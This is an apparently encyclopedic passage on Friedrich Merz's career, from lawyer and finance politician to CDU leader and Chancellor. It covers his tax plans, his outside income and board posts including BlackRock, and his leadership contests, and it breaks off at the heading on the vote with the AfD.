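# Friedrich Merz: career from corporate lawyer and CDU leader to German Chancellor

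## Legal training and parliamentary career, 1976–2009

Friedrich Merz (born 11 November 1955 in Brilon, North Rhine-Westphalia) is a German lawyer and politician. He has been Chancellor of Germany since 6 May 2025 and leader of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the main centre-right party, since January 2022. He joined the CDU in 1972 and sat in the European Parliament from 1989 to 1994. He then sat in the German federal parliament until 2009, worked in business and law, and returned to parliament in 2021.

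The CDU stands for election in every German state except Bavaria, where its sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), stands instead. Germans call the pair the Union, or CDU/CSU. In the Bundestag, the directly elected federal parliament that elects the Chancellor, the two parties form a single parliamentary group with one chair and an agreed line on most votes. The chair of the largest opposition group is called the leader of the opposition. For most of Merz's career, the Union's chief rival has been the Social Democratic Party (SPD), the main centre-left party and, since May 2025, his coalition partner.

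The governments of the sixteen states vote on federal laws in a second chamber, the Bundesrat. Each state has between three and six votes and must cast them as a block. Some laws, including most tax laws that affect the states' revenue, need the Bundesrat's consent. It can only object to other laws, and the Bundestag can override its objection. Consent requires a majority of all the votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Parties that govern a state together usually agree to abstain when they disagree on a federal bill. An opposition with enough partners in state governments can therefore stop a Chancellor's tax law, provided those partners do not give in.

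### Law, the chemical industry and the European Parliament

Merz studied law from 1976, first in Bonn and then in Marburg. According to his official CV, the German Federal Government's *Friedrich Merz*, he passed the first state examination in 1982, served a legal clerkship at the Regional Court of Saarbrücken, and passed the second examination in 1985.

Germany trains judges, prosecutors and attorneys together. After passing a first examination at the end of their university course, candidates enter a clerkship, a paid rotation through courts, a prosecutor's office, public administration and a law firm. A second examination tests practical work, such as drafting a judgment from a case file, and confers the "qualification for judicial office" under the German Judiciary Act. Holders may apply to become judges or prosecutors, and attorneys need the same qualification for admission, so a judge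 can move into private practice without further training.

Merz worked as a judge at the Saarbrücken District Court, in the lowest tier of the ordinary courts, from 1985 to 1986. He then became an attorney and worked for the Verband der Chemischen Industrie, the German chemical industry's trade association, until 1989. Hennecke's *Friedrich Merz*, a biographical essay for the CDU-linked Konrad Adenauer Foundation, describes the post as that of an in-house attorney. The English version of his official CV lists it as "speaker", probably a translation of *Referent*, the German word for a policy officer.

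In 1989, aged 33, he won a seat in the European Parliament. The Parliament's record of his membership, *Friedrich MERZ*, lists him on the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs and Industrial Policy for the whole term, from July 1989 to July 1994. He also belonged to the bodies that handled relations with Malta, which applied to join the European Community in 1990. He was an ordinary member of all of these. The committee dealt with economic policy while member states were completing the single market and negotiating the treaty that led to the euro, but the Parliament had limited power over either.

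### Finance politics in Bonn

In 1994 Merz won the constituency of Hochsauerlandkreis, the rural district around his home town, with an absolute majority of the constituency vote, as he did at each election up to 2005. He joined the Finance Committee and in 1996 began leading the Union's members on it. That job largely involves negotiating the group's position on each tax bill and defending it against the other parties and sometimes the group's own ministers.

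In that role he helped draft the Petersberg Principles, the tax programme with which Chancellor Helmut Kohl's coalition of the Union and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) tried to answer complaints that Germany had become an unattractive place to invest. The programme aimed to lower income and company tax rates and pay for part of the cut by closing exemptions. In a talk that year, Merz (1997) argued that cutting the lowest income tax rate costs more than cutting the top rate, because every taxpayer benefits from a lower rate on the first slice of income, while few pay the top rate. He therefore rejected the demand that any cut in the top rate should wait until the government had abolished enough tax breaks to pay for it, and wanted rates lowered across the whole schedule. He also recalled the CDU's bitter internal dispute in the 1980s over whether to cut the top rate from 56 to 53 per cent,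 and said such quarrels belonged to the past.

The opposition attacked the programme's cost, and its timing was poor. According to the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 13/175* (1997), the minutes of the sitting of 15 May 1997, a new official estimate had just revealed a shortfall in that year's tax revenue, which Gregor Gysi of the left-wing PDS put at 18 billion marks. Gysi said the planned reform would cost over 50 billion on top of that and that the coalition had not explained how it would make up the loss. The SPD-led states used their Bundesrat majority to stop the reform later that year. Hennecke calls the whole effort belated and in vain. Merz nonetheless gained experience from it, and his own plan six years later had the same central bargain of lower rates in exchange for fewer exemptions.

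### The vote on marital rape

At the same sitting in May 1997, after Merz had spoken on European monetary union, the Bundestag voted on a bill to make rape within marriage punishable as rape. Opponents have held this vote against him more often than any other.

Until then, German law had counted only rape outside marriage as rape, as a Bundestag committee report of April 1996 explained. Prosecutors could charge a husband with coercion, which carried up to five years in prison. By the mid-1990s most of the Union accepted that this had to change, and the remaining dispute was over an "objection clause" that would let a wife stop her husband's prosecution by declaring her objection. The Bundestag passed a Union bill with such a clause on 9 May 1996. In *Zaghafte Versuche einer Reform der sexuellen Gewaltdelikte*, a legal commentary on the bill, Frommel noted that it treated marital rape as a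 serious crime and widened the law's narrow idea of violence. The SPD and the Greens still opposed the bill because of the clause. The Bundesrat lodged an objection on 18 October (Bundestag, *Strafrechtsänderungsgesetz*, 1996), and the bill never took effect.

Women from the SPD, the Greens, the FDP and the CDU then led a cross-party bill without the clause. Supporters of the clause wanted a wife to be able to stop a trial that could end her marriage. Critics thought it would expose her to pressure from the man she had accused. Karin Schubert, a state minister from Saxony-Anhalt, argued in the debate that nobody can bully a woman into halting the proceedings if she has no power to halt them. Horst Eylmann, a CDU member who reported on the bill for the legal committee, thought both sides overrated the issue. He said that almost no case reached a court unless the woman reported it, so the decision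 was hers with or without a clause. He appealed to colleagues who had fought for the clause not to vote against the bill merely because it was missing.

Merz voted no, as did the labour minister, Norbert Blüm, and the later CSU leader Horst Seehofer. Angela Merkel, then environment minister, and Wolfgang Schäuble, then chair of the Union's group, voted yes. The final count in the Bundestag minutes was 470 in favour, 138 against and 35 abstentions.

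Merz did not speak in the debate and was not among the three members who filed written explanations. His vote is usually defended on the grounds that he had supported a similar bill a year earlier. Herr (2025), in *Seine Zeit ist gekommen*, a profile in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, reports that Merz supported the 1996 bill and opposed its successor because the objection clause had been removed. Herr is critical of Merz and describes his later attempts to explain himself as clumsy, which makes this account more credible. Eylmann's appeal also confirms that a faction in the Union cared about the clause. If the account is right, the common charge that Merz wanted marital rape to stay legal is false. However, he did prefer no change that day to a change without the clause, and a majority for his side would have left the old definition in force.

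### Leader of the opposition, 2000–2002

Kohl lost the 1998 election to Gerhard Schröder of the SPD, who formed a coalition with the Greens. Schäuble took over the CDU and remained chair of the parliamentary group. Merz became one of his deputies, responsible for finance and the economy, and became known for his debates with two SPD finance ministers, Oskar Lafontaine and Hans Eichel.

A scandal then removed most of the people ahead of him. In late 1999 Kohl admitted that he had accepted donations to the CDU without making the declarations the law required, and he refused to name the donors. Schäuble admitted that he had taken 100,000 marks in cash from an arms dealer, and in February 2000 he gave up both of his posts. The party needed successors who had played no part in the affair. Merz, who had been in the Bundestag for little more than five years, became group chair unopposed at the age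 of 44, and Merkel became party leader that spring. The CDU now had separate leaders for the party and its parliamentary group, who were almost the same age and could each expect to be a candidate for Chancellor.

Merz's first large contest was over tax. In March 2000 the Union tabled the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung einer Steuerreform für Wachstum und Beschäftigung* (2000) as a rival to Schröder's tax reform. The bill would have provided relief of 50.5 billion marks, 33.5 billion of it from 2001 and the rest from 2003, and cut corporation tax on retained profits from 40 to 30 per cent. Schröder's own bill also cut taxes, so the parties argued about the size and design of the relief, particularly how to tax companies and their shareholders. Merz and Merkel, urged on by the CSU leader Edmund Stoiber, decided to block the government's bill in the Bundesrat and force a better one.

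The plan depended on the states where the CDU governed with the SPD, which would normally have abstained and so sunk the bill. Schröder negotiated with them one by one and offered financial concessions. Berlin, Brandenburg and Bremen, including their CDU ministers, voted with him at the Bundesrat's last session in Bonn in July 2000, and the law passed. According to a later summary by the CDU's Schleswig-Holstein branch, the entry rate fell from 19.9 per cent in 2001 to 15 per cent in 2005, and the top rate from 48.5 to 42 per cent. Hennecke judges that the defeat was painful but did Merz little harm within the party. It did expose a limit of his post, since a group chair cannot instruct anyone in a state government. Regional politicians with budgets to balance had good reason to prefer Schröder's offer to a Union principle.

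That October, Merz started the longest-lasting debate of his time as group leader by demanding that immigrants accept a German *Leitkultur* ("guiding" or "leading" culture). The word came from Bassam Tibi, a Syrian-born political scientist in Göttingen. Hennecke interprets this as a demand only for loyalty to the constitution and its liberal values, as the minimum people of different origins need to live together, and attributes the uproar solely to the choice of word.

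His critics pointed out that Tibi had written of a European guiding culture, which included democracy, secular government and human rights, and that Merz had replaced "European" with "German". The constitution already binds everyone who lives in the country, they argued, so a demand for loyalty to it needs no theory of culture. If the phrase added anything, it added the customs of the majority, and so ranked people who had grown up with them above those who had not. The dispute was more heated because Germany had seen a series of attacks on foreigners and synagogues that year. In November Paul Spiegel, the president of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, asked a large rally in Berlin whether such attacks were the guiding culture in question.

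Merz's explanation at the time supports the narrow reading, but the later history of the term somewhat supports the critics. The programme that the CDU adopted in May 2024, with Merz as leader, commits the party to *Leitkultur* as an "awareness of homeland and belonging" (quoted by Herr). This goes beyond obeying the constitution, which a person can do without any such feeling.

### Merkel takes the group

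In early 2001, with Merkel's standing weak, Merz called the parliamentary group the party's centre of expertise and signalled that he, as its chair, was a conceivable candidate for Chancellor. Hennecke, otherwise friendly to him, calls this slightly presumptuous. Neither Merz nor Merkel had enough support, and many of the CDU's regional leaders preferred Stoiber, whose party, the CSU, had come through the donations scandal intact. Merkel visited Stoiber at home in Wolfratshausen and offered him the candidacy before her rivals could force her to. Herr says Merz helped prevent a Merkel candidacy, together with the CSU and the Andean Pact, an informal network of western German CDU politicians.

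Merz lost the chair of the parliamentary group after the September 2002 election. Stoiber was narrowly defeated and returned to governing Bavaria, and Merkel claimed the post with his support, arguing that the opposition needed one leader. Merz had led the group for two and a half years without any major failure after the tax vote, but he held no party office from which to resist her. He accepted his old position of deputy chair, with a wide brief that included economic, financial and social policy.

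### The tax return on a beer mat

In 2003 Schröder announced Agenda 2010, a set of cuts and reforms to unemployment benefits and the labour market, and the CDU wanted reforms of its own. The former federal President Roman Herzog drew up a proposal for health and social insurance, and Merz used his brief to write the income tax plan for which Germans still remember him. He said that citizens should be able to calculate their tax on a beer mat.

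The CDU's party conference in Leipzig approved the tax plan by an overwhelming majority. *CDU Approves Dramatic Tax Reform Plan* (2 December 2003), a report by the German international broadcaster DW, gives the main terms: tax rates of 12, 24 and 36 per cent, and an end to most tax breaks. Each person's first €8,000 would have been tax-free, or €16,000 for a married couple. The plan would also have cut the legal categories of income from seven to four.

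The beer mat fairly represented the simplicity of Merz's proposed rates. Above the allowance, the German income tax rate on each additional euro rises continuously according to a formula, and taxpayers look up the result in a table or leave it to software. Merz proposed fixed bands, with the second starting at €16,000 and the third at €40,000. For a single person with a taxable income of €50,000, the tax would be calculated as follows:

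| Slice of income | Rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| First €8,000 | 0% | €0 |
| €8,000 to €16,000 | 12% | €960 |
| €16,000 to €40,000 | 24% | €5,760 |
| €40,000 to €50,000 | 36% | €3,600 |
| Total | | €10,320 |

Under the schedule that took effect in 2005, with an allowance of €7,664 and rates from 15 to 42 per cent, the same person owed about €13,100. The plan would have saved that person nearly €2,800 a year. The saving would have risen with income, from about €930 at €20,000 to almost €5,800 at €100,000, and more slowly as a share of income.

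These figures assume that taxable income stays the same, but the other half of Merz's plan was designed to change it by removing deductions. If the person with €50,000 could have deducted €7,000 under the 2005 rules, for a long commute and other costs, and none of it under Merz's, the two tax bills would have been about equal. Anyone at that income with larger deductions would have paid more under Merz's plan. Deductions also make tax returns long, so although the three round rates were easy to apply, the form would have shrunk to the size of a beer mat only if the exemptions had been abolished, and each exemption had the support of a group of taxpayers.

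Two such groups, the CDU's employees' wing and the CSU, had played little part at Leipzig. Members of the employees' wing had the most to lose from ending tax reliefs for commuters and shift workers. The CSU had a competing model by the Bavarian finance minister, Kurt Faltlhauser, and the Union could not present a common policy without the CSU. The CDU also could not enact a new income tax by itself, because that required a majority in the Bundestag, while its strength in the Bundesrat only allowed it to obstruct Schröder's bills.

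On 7 March 2004 the leaderships of the two parties agreed on a joint "immediate programme" in place of the full Leipzig design. Later that month Merz, Meister and colleagues put a version called "Konzept 21" before the Bundestag in *Ein modernes Steuerrecht für Deutschland* (2004). As a motion, it called for a policy but did not change the law. The Finance Committee reported on it a year later (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses*, 2005). By then Merz, the motion's first signatory, had left the leadership.

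Merz gave up his posts in the parliamentary group and the party at the end of 2004. Hennecke attributes the decision to disappointment over the compromises with the CSU, which had significantly diluted the tax plan. Others see it as the end of his contest with Merkel, who now led both the party and the group. The two explanations are compatible. Merz was now a deputy and no longer one of the leaders, so he could design a policy and win a conference's support for it, but the party leaders negotiated its final form.

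The early election of 2005 made Merkel Chancellor by a very thin margin, leading a coalition with the SPD. The SPD was nearly as strong as the Union in that government, and Hennecke writes that there was no room for Merz as a minister. Merz kept his seat and moved to the Legal Affairs Committee. He also expanded his paid work as a lawyer and joined an unsuccessful constitutional complaint against the rules on disclosing outside income. He did not stand for re-election in 2009 and left the Bundestag that autumn after fifteen years.

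## Work as a corporate lawyer and company board member

Merz practised law for years before he left the Bundestag in 2009. He worked first at Cornelius Bartenbach Haesemann and from 2004 in the Düsseldorf office of Mayer Brown, an international firm founded in Chicago. A 2017 speaker's biography gives slightly different dates, listing him as a partner from 2005 and a senior counsel from 2014.

According to Mayer Brown's profile of Merz, he worked at the firm until the end of 2021, and his fields were company law, mergers and acquisitions, compliance, banking and finance. In an acquisition, lawyers check the target company's contracts and debts for hidden risks, negotiate the purchase agreement and seek any required regulatory approval. Compliance lawyers help companies set up internal controls so that staff obey the law. The profile names no clients, which is normal because German attorneys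 owe their clients confidentiality. His best-documented assignment is the attempted sale of the bank WestLB in 2010–11.

While still a member of parliament, Merz admitted that he spent a good half of his time on outside work, according to Spiegel Online's *Politiker-Nebenverdienste* (2007). By then he held board seats at the insurer AXA, the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse and the chemical company BASF. In the first nine months of the parliamentary term that began in 2005, he did not speak once in the chamber, while the most frequent speaker, Heinrich Kolb of the FDP, spoke 20 times. Speeches are a poor measure of committee work, but Merz's division of his time was unusual. *Das Abgeordnetenmandat* (Pehle, 2007) cites a survey in which members reported working 65 hours a week on parliamentary business when the Bundestag was sitting. The median member spent no time on another occupation.

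### The case over outside income

In 2005 the SPD-Green government tightened the rules on outside work. DW's *Transparency Rules* (2007) recounts that the public had learned that some politicians were on company payrolls without seeming to do much for the money. The new law stated that parliamentary work must be at the centre of a member's activity, though other jobs remained legal. Members had to report each outside job that paid more than €1,000 a month or €10,000 a year, and the Bundestag published the income in one of three bands, the highest being "over €7,000". Members who broke the rules risked a fine of up to half a year's parliamentary pay, about €42,000 at the time.

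Nine members from the CDU, CSU, SPD and FDP challenged the law at the Federal Constitutional Court in 2006. Merz, the best known of them, filed his own application. He argued that his profession made him independent of his party and parliamentary group, because a member who can earn a living elsewhere does not depend on being nominated again. He also warned that the rules would fill parliament with civil servants and career politicians. He considered the threat of fines a violation of Article 38 of the constitution, under which members follow only their conscience. The applicants added that ministers who also sit in the Bundestag cannot put their parliamentary work first either, but are not accused of having a side job.

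Some other objections were more practical. Kolb ran a family firm with his brother and feared that publishing his own salary would reveal his brother's and give competitors too much information about the business. He also complained in his application, which the Bundestag summarised in its list of pending cases, that lawyers were treated unequally. Those who took a share of their firm's profits had to declare only the shareholding, while others had to declare what they earned.

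The court ruled on 4 July 2007, with its eight judges split four to four on disclosure. The court cannot find a breach of the constitution on a tied vote, so the applications failed. The four judges who upheld the law held that voters have a right to know who pays their representatives and roughly how much (Federal Constitutional Court, 2007). They argued that members need, above all, independence from interests that pay them, because voters have no say over that kind of influence. They saw a particular danger in the liberal professions, such as law, where a member can easily turn political influence into private income. They also held that this general risk was enough to justify disclosure, so Parliament did not have to prove a conflict of interest in each case.

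The other four judges thought that a profession keeps members rooted in society and stops them from worrying too much about what their party wants. They feared that the media would publicly shame members over gross income figures that are uninformative without context, and would have allowed compulsory disclosure only where the information pointed to a possible conflict of interest. All eight judges accepted the clause that put parliamentary work at the centre, but these four accepted it only on condition that nobody counted members' hours.

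In an open letter to CDU officials in his constituency, Merz wrote that the judgment contained equally good arguments for both positions. One group of judges worried about members depending on their party, and the other about members depending on whoever pays them. An outside job can make a member less dependent on the party but create dependence on the payer. The law let Merz keep his jobs, and so the independence he said they gave him, but required disclosure. His argument was therefore stronger against a ban on outside work, which nobody had enacted, than against disclosure.

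The rules also required less disclosure than the dispute suggested. Gregor Hackmack of the transparency website abgeordnetenwatch.de told the broadcaster ZDF that Merz's seat at Deutsche Börse was worth €100,000, but that Merz had to declare only that it brought him more than €7,000. Pehle likewise found the income bands too crude to be very useful. The Bundestag replaced them with ten bands in 2013 and began requiring exact amounts in 2021.

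### The sale of WestLB

WestLB was the *Landesbank*, or public regional bank, of North Rhine-Westphalia. The state owned it with regional associations and the local savings banks, for which it acted as a central bank. It had become an investment bank and lost heavily on complex securities in the financial crisis. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 December 2011 on the State aid C 40/2009* (2013), the owners guaranteed up to €5 billion of losses, the federal bank rescue fund SoFFin put in €3 billion of capital, and a "bad bank" took over assets with a nominal value of about €77 billion.

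European law restricts such aid because it gives the bank an advantage over competitors. The Commission therefore approved the guarantee in 2009 on condition that WestLB halve its balance sheet and that its owners put it up for sale in an open tender. If they found no buyer, the bank would have to stop taking new business after 2011. An independent trustee was to run the sale alongside an investment bank. The Commission's decision does not name the trustee, but the task and dates match Merz's appointment by SoFFin in 2010.

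The tender opened on 30 September 2010 and produced no offer that the owners considered economically acceptable. A buyer would have taken on a bank with assets of €191.5 billion and a possible obligation to repay some of its aid. In November 2010 the Commission extended its investigation into whether WestLB had received too much. The owners also disagreed among themselves. On 15 February 2011, shortly before a deadline, they sent Brussels three different ideas: selling the bank, shrinking it further, or turning part of it into a service bank for the savings banks. The weekly Jungle World already thought a sale of the whole bank far-fetched.

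In June 2011 the owners and the federal authorities agreed to break up WestLB. Another Landesbank, Helaba, was to take the savings bank business, and the bad bank would take whatever the owners could not sell by mid-2012. Even in the more favourable case in the restructuring plan, running down the remainder was expected to cost between €3 billion and €6 billion over five years.

German media reported that Merz received €5,000 a day, including weekends, and €1.98 million in total, which implies 396 paid days, or about thirteen months. Critics objected that a public fund had agreed to pay so much for a sale that never happened, and to pay for weekends too.

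The daily rate is easier to defend than the number of days. Over an eight-hour day it is €625 an hour, which is high but not extraordinary for a senior lawyer on a large bank sale. It also makes sense not to tie a trustee's pay to success, because a trustee who earns nothing without a sale has an incentive to recommend a bad offer. Neither point justifies a contract that covered every day of the week. The failure of the sale is weak evidence against Merz, since the owners had the final say and he had no control over the Commission's investigation.

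### BlackRock

In 2016 Merz became chairman of the supervisory board of BlackRock Asset Management Deutschland AG, the German subsidiary of BlackRock, an American company that invests money for pension funds, insurers, governments and private savers. According to DW's *German police raid BlackRock offices* (2018), BlackRock managed more than $6.4 trillion and was the largest shareholder in the companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index.

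A German stock corporation, or AG, has two boards. The management board runs the company. The supervisory board appoints the managers, can dismiss them for good cause, checks the annual accounts and can inspect the company's books. It can reserve the right to approve certain major decisions, such as large acquisitions, but the law forbids it to take over the management. Nobody may sit on both boards, except a supervisor who temporarily stands in for an absent manager. The supervisory board's chairman prepares and leads its meetings and keeps in touch with the managers between meetings, but cannot give them orders. The supervisory board must approve any contract under which one of its members sells the company advice, because otherwise the managers could pay their own overseers.

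Merz's 2017 speaker's biography also describes him as a senior adviser to BlackRock, "fostering relationships with key clients, regulators and governmental bodies in Germany", who worked closely with the German managers. Governments were BlackRock's customers as well as its regulators. Years before Merz joined, the company had reviewed Germany's valuation of the assets that WestLB moved to its bad bank and found the figures sufficiently cautious.

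On 6 November 2018, while Merz was running for the CDU leadership, Cologne prosecutors searched the Munich offices of BlackRock's German subsidiary in an investigation of "cum-ex" trades. In these trades, traders passed shares among themselves around the day a company paid its dividend. Germany withholds tax on dividends, and some investors can claim it back. The trades made it look as if two parties owned the same shares at once, so both could claim a refund of tax that only one had paid. BlackRock said it was cooperating fully and that the investigation concerned transactions from 2007 to 2011, according to Fox Business' *German offices of BlackRock searched in tax probe*.

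Merz had joined five years after the end of that period, too late to have taken part in the trades, and investigators said they did not suspect him of any wrongdoing. He said he had told the managers to look into everything and hand over documents to the authorities. Reuters reported that he had also condemned such trades (O'Donnell and Inverardi, 2018). As chairman from 2016, he shared responsibility for how the company dealt with its past, and his public response was what the post required. He left the board in 2020.

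### Other posts and income

Merz held more than a dozen company posts after 2004, many of them at the same time. The main ones apart from BlackRock were:

| Organisation | Business | Merz's post | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Börse | Stock exchange operator | Supervisory board member | 2005–2015 |
| Stadler Rail | Swiss train manufacturer | Member of the board of directors | 2006–2020 |
| AXA Konzern | Insurance | Supervisory board member | 2007–2014 |
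| WEPA | Toilet and hygiene paper | Supervisory board chairman | From 2009 |
| HSBC Trinkaus | Banking | Advisory board chairman | 2010–2019 |
| Cologne Bonn Airport | Airport operator | Supervisory board chairman | 2017–2020 |

From 2009 to 2019 he also chaired Atlantik-Brücke ("Atlantic Bridge"), an association founded in 1952 to strengthen ties between Germany and the United States. It kept him in contact with politicians and executives in both countries while he held no elected office. From late 2017 he advised the government of North Rhine-Westphalia, without pay, on Brexit and transatlantic relations. This role overlapped with his work for BlackRock, which employed him to cultivate relations with public authorities.

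Merz first disclosed his income in November 2018, telling *Bild am Sonntag* that he earned about €1 million a year (Reuters, *'I earn around a million euros', German conservative Merz tells Bild*, 2018). This put him well inside the top one per cent of German earners, though that month he placed himself in the "upper middle class", which may describe how he saw his background.

### His books on the economy

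In his 2008 book *Mehr Kapitalismus wagen* ("Dare more capitalism"), Merz defended the market economy as the financial crisis was turning many Germans against it. The title plays on the promise to "dare more democracy" made by Willy Brandt, SPD Chancellor from 1969. Merz argued that competition and private enterprise create the wealth that a fair society depends on, and that the state should leave more to individual responsibility. In 2010 he published *Was jetzt zu tun ist* ("What must be done now") with Wolfgang Clement, a former economics minister under Schröder who had since left the SPD.

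Hennecke notes that Merz's books and speeches of these years also criticised the debts of European governments and the loose monetary policy that made borrowing cheap. Critics of such policy usually argue that low interest rates let governments put off spending cuts and reforms while savers lose income. Defenders replied that higher rates during the euro crisis would have deepened the recession and might have broken up the currency.

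WestLB's history partly supports both sides of the argument about capitalism. Its losses came from the kind of securities trading that had discredited the financial industry, but its owners were public bodies that had let a bank with a local public purpose gamble on international markets.

### Manager or lobbyist?

Merz's supporters say these years gave him a qualification that most career politicians lack. According to *Friedrich Merz's Failed Quest to Be a New Angela Merkel*, they see his board seats as proof of business competence. He learned how large companies raise money, buy other companies and deal with regulators, and he had to judge the work of senior managers.

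None of Merz's main corporate posts put him in charge of a company's daily business, and German law barred him from managing the companies whose supervisory boards he sat on. The nearest exception was Stadler Rail, because a Swiss company has a single board of directors with ultimate responsibility for its strategy and organisation. Even there, directors normally leave daily business to executives, and Merz was one of several members. At WestLB he ran the sale of the bank but not its operations. Merz therefore had business experience, but little evidence supports the stronger claim that he had experience as a manager.

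His critics more often call him a lobbyist. DW's *Merkel rival's deep ties to shadow banks and 'dark pools'* (2018) described him as a highly paid lobbyist for a global financial institution, and *New Merz cabinet raises concerns over lobbying*, published after he became Chancellor, used the same word. His second job at BlackRock comes much closer to justifying it than his chairmanship, since overseeing managers is not lobbying. Someone a company pays to build relationships with regulators and government bodies is a lobbyist in the ordinary sense, even if he also looks after clients and never asks for a particular law.

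The job description does not list the officials he met or what he wanted from them, and Germany had no federal lobbying register until 2022, two years after he left. It is fair to say that lobbying was part of his work for BlackRock, but that alone does not show that he changed any government decision.

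## Winning the party leadership and the chancellorship, 2018–2025

In October 2018 Angela Merkel announced that she would give up the CDU leadership after 18 years but stay on as Chancellor until 2021. Merz, nine years out of parliament and still chairman of BlackRock's German supervisory board, declared his candidacy at once. He needed three attempts. His main opponents were Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, the party's general secretary, then Armin Laschet, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, and finally Norbert Röttgen, a former environment minister. Höhne, in *Mehr innerparteiliche Demokratie wagen*, a study of how the CDU and SPD choose their leaders, gives the counts:

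| Contest | Voters | First round | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Conference delegates | Kramp-Karrenbauer 450, Merz 392, Jens Spahn 157 | Kramp-Karrenbauer 517, Merz 482 |
| January 2021 | Conference delegates | Merz 385, Laschet 380, Röttgen 224 | Laschet 521, Merz 466 |
| December 2021 | All party members | Merz 158,328, Röttgen 65,779, Helge Braun 30,850 | Not needed |

### Two defeats

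In 2018 Kramp-Karrenbauer was Merkel's preferred successor and promised to keep the party in the centre. Merz promised a clearer conservative and pro-business line, which he said could bring the CDU back to 40 per cent and halve the vote of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that had entered the Bundestag a year earlier. Wolfgang Schäuble, the former party leader, supported him. According to DW's *Kramp-Karrenbauer succeeds Merkel as CDU party chief* (2018), Merz's speech to the delegates started slowly and was rather impersonal, which may have cost him votes.

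Spahn, the health minister, was also a conservative. Merz needed about 108 of Spahn's 157 votes to win the runoff but got 90, assuming nobody else switched sides. Afterwards Merz asked his supporters to back Kramp-Karrenbauer but declined to stand for any other party office. He therefore had no formal role in the party leadership, although from 2019 he was deputy chairman of the Economic Council, a business association close to the CDU.

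In February 2020, CDU members of the Thuringian state parliament voted with the AfD to make a Free Democrat state premier, against Kramp-Karrenbauer's wishes. Within days she announced her resignation, after little more than a year as party leader. The pandemic delayed the election of her successor until January 2021, and Merz accused the "party establishment" of using the delay to stop him.

Merz led Laschet by five votes in the first round but gained only 81 in the second, while Laschet gained 141, mostly from Röttgen's supporters. A weakness that Hennecke identifies in Merz's candidacy may explain this. With the Greens rising in the polls, delegates had to ask which parties would govern with a CDU that he led. On the day of his defeat, Merz offered to join Merkel's cabinet as economy minister, a post already held by his party colleague Peter Altmaier, but Merkel declined. Laschet later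 gave him a place in his election campaign team.

### The members' ballot

The Union won only 24.1 per cent in the September 2021 election, its worst result until then, and Laschet gave up the leadership. On 30 October the chairs of the CDU's district associations demanded that all members choose his successor. The federal executive agreed three days later. According to the CDU's *Bericht der Bundesgeschäftsstelle* (2022), more than 250,000 people, two-thirds of the membership, took part, and slightly more than half of them voted online.

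The change moved the decision from conference delegates to ordinary members. A CDU conference has 1,001 delegates, about 0.3 per cent of the membership. Höhne explains that most of them belong to the party's middle and upper ranks, as local and regional officers, members of parliaments or ministers. Many had made their careers under Merkel, and their jobs depended on the party's ability to find coalition partners. Ordinary members had less to lose from a change of course. Hennecke writes that Merz's popularity among them made him the clear favourite once the party had decided on a ballot.

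Merz won 62.1 per cent of the members' votes, compared with 47 per cent of the delegates' in January. The new procedure cannot account for the whole difference, because his opponents and the party's situation had also changed. Laschet's defeat had damaged the case for continuity, and no state premier stood against Merz this time. The party was now in opposition and had less immediate need of coalition partners.

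Merz had also changed his approach. He chose Mario Czaja, from the party's social wing, as his candidate for general secretary and promised "no right-wing pivot", as The Irish Times reported. Delegates might well have elected him under these conditions, but the ballot made his victory much safer and gave him a mandate that neither of his predecessors had. The conference still had to elect him formally, which it did in January 2022 with 94.6 per cent of the vote.

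### Leader of the opposition again

Merz had already returned to the Bundestag in 2021. He won the local party's nomination in Hochsauerlandkreis over Patrick Sensburg, who had succeeded him there in 2009, and then won the seat directly. In February 2022 he also replaced Ralph Brinkhaus as chair of the parliamentary group. He benefited from the argument that the opposition should have a single leader, which Merkel had used to remove him from the same post twenty years earlier.

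The Chancellor was Olaf Scholz of the SPD, in coalition with the Greens and the FDP. Merz supported Scholz on the largest decision of the coalition's first year, a €100 billion fund for the armed forces after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The fund needed a constitutional amendment because it lay outside the debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing. Merz also pressed Scholz to send Ukraine heavier weapons.

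Merz was more successful at obstructing the government's domestic policy than in 2000, when Schröder had bought off the states. In November 2022 the Union's state governments refused to approve the *Bürgergeld*, a new basic income benefit for the unemployed. The federal government then dropped a planned six-month period largely free of job centre sanctions and lowered the amount of savings claimants could keep.

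The Union's members challenged the government's transfer of €60 billion in unused pandemic borrowing to a climate fund, and in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the transfer void. The ruling enforced the debt brake strictly and left the government short of money for its plans. The coalition argued over budgets for the next year and broke up over one in November 2024.

Merz's comments on migrants attracted more public attention than any of this. In September 2022 he accused Ukrainian refugees of "social tourism", meaning travelling back and forth to draw German benefits. Critics replied that no figures supported the claim, and he apologised for the word the next day. In January 2023, after attacks on police and firefighters in Berlin on New Year's Eve, he spoke of "little pashas", schoolboys from migrant families whose fathers would not let women teachers discipline them.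 Critics said he was stigmatising children because of their origins. Merz stood by the phrase, saying he was describing a problem teachers knew.

That September he said that rejected asylum seekers were having their teeth redone while Germans could not get appointments. German law then entitled asylum seekers to little more than treatment for acute illness and pain in their first 18 months, and to roughly the same care as other patients after that. Merz's claim about treatment therefore had some basis for people who had stayed for years, but the head of the dentists' professional body denied that they were taking appointments from Germans.

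Under Merz, the CDU's new basic programme of May 2024 revived *Leitkultur* and called for a compulsory year of service for young people. It also proposed moving asylum seekers to safe countries outside the EU, where they would have their claims examined and, if successful, receive protection. The Union's election manifesto of December 2024 added promises to cap company taxes at 25 per cent, lower income taxes, replace the *Bürgergeld* with a stricter benefit and turn asylum seekers away at Germany's borders. The German Economic Institute, which employers finance, estimated that the tax cuts would cost around €90 billion a year. Merz expected economic growth and welfare savings to cover much of this, and the manifesto pledged to keep the debt brake.

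By then he was the Union's candidate for Chancellor. Hendrik Wüst, Laschet's successor in North Rhine-Westphalia, and the CSU leader Markus Söder both stood aside for him in September 2024. This spared the Union a repeat of 2021, when Söder and Laschet fought over the candidacy in public.

### The vote with the AfD

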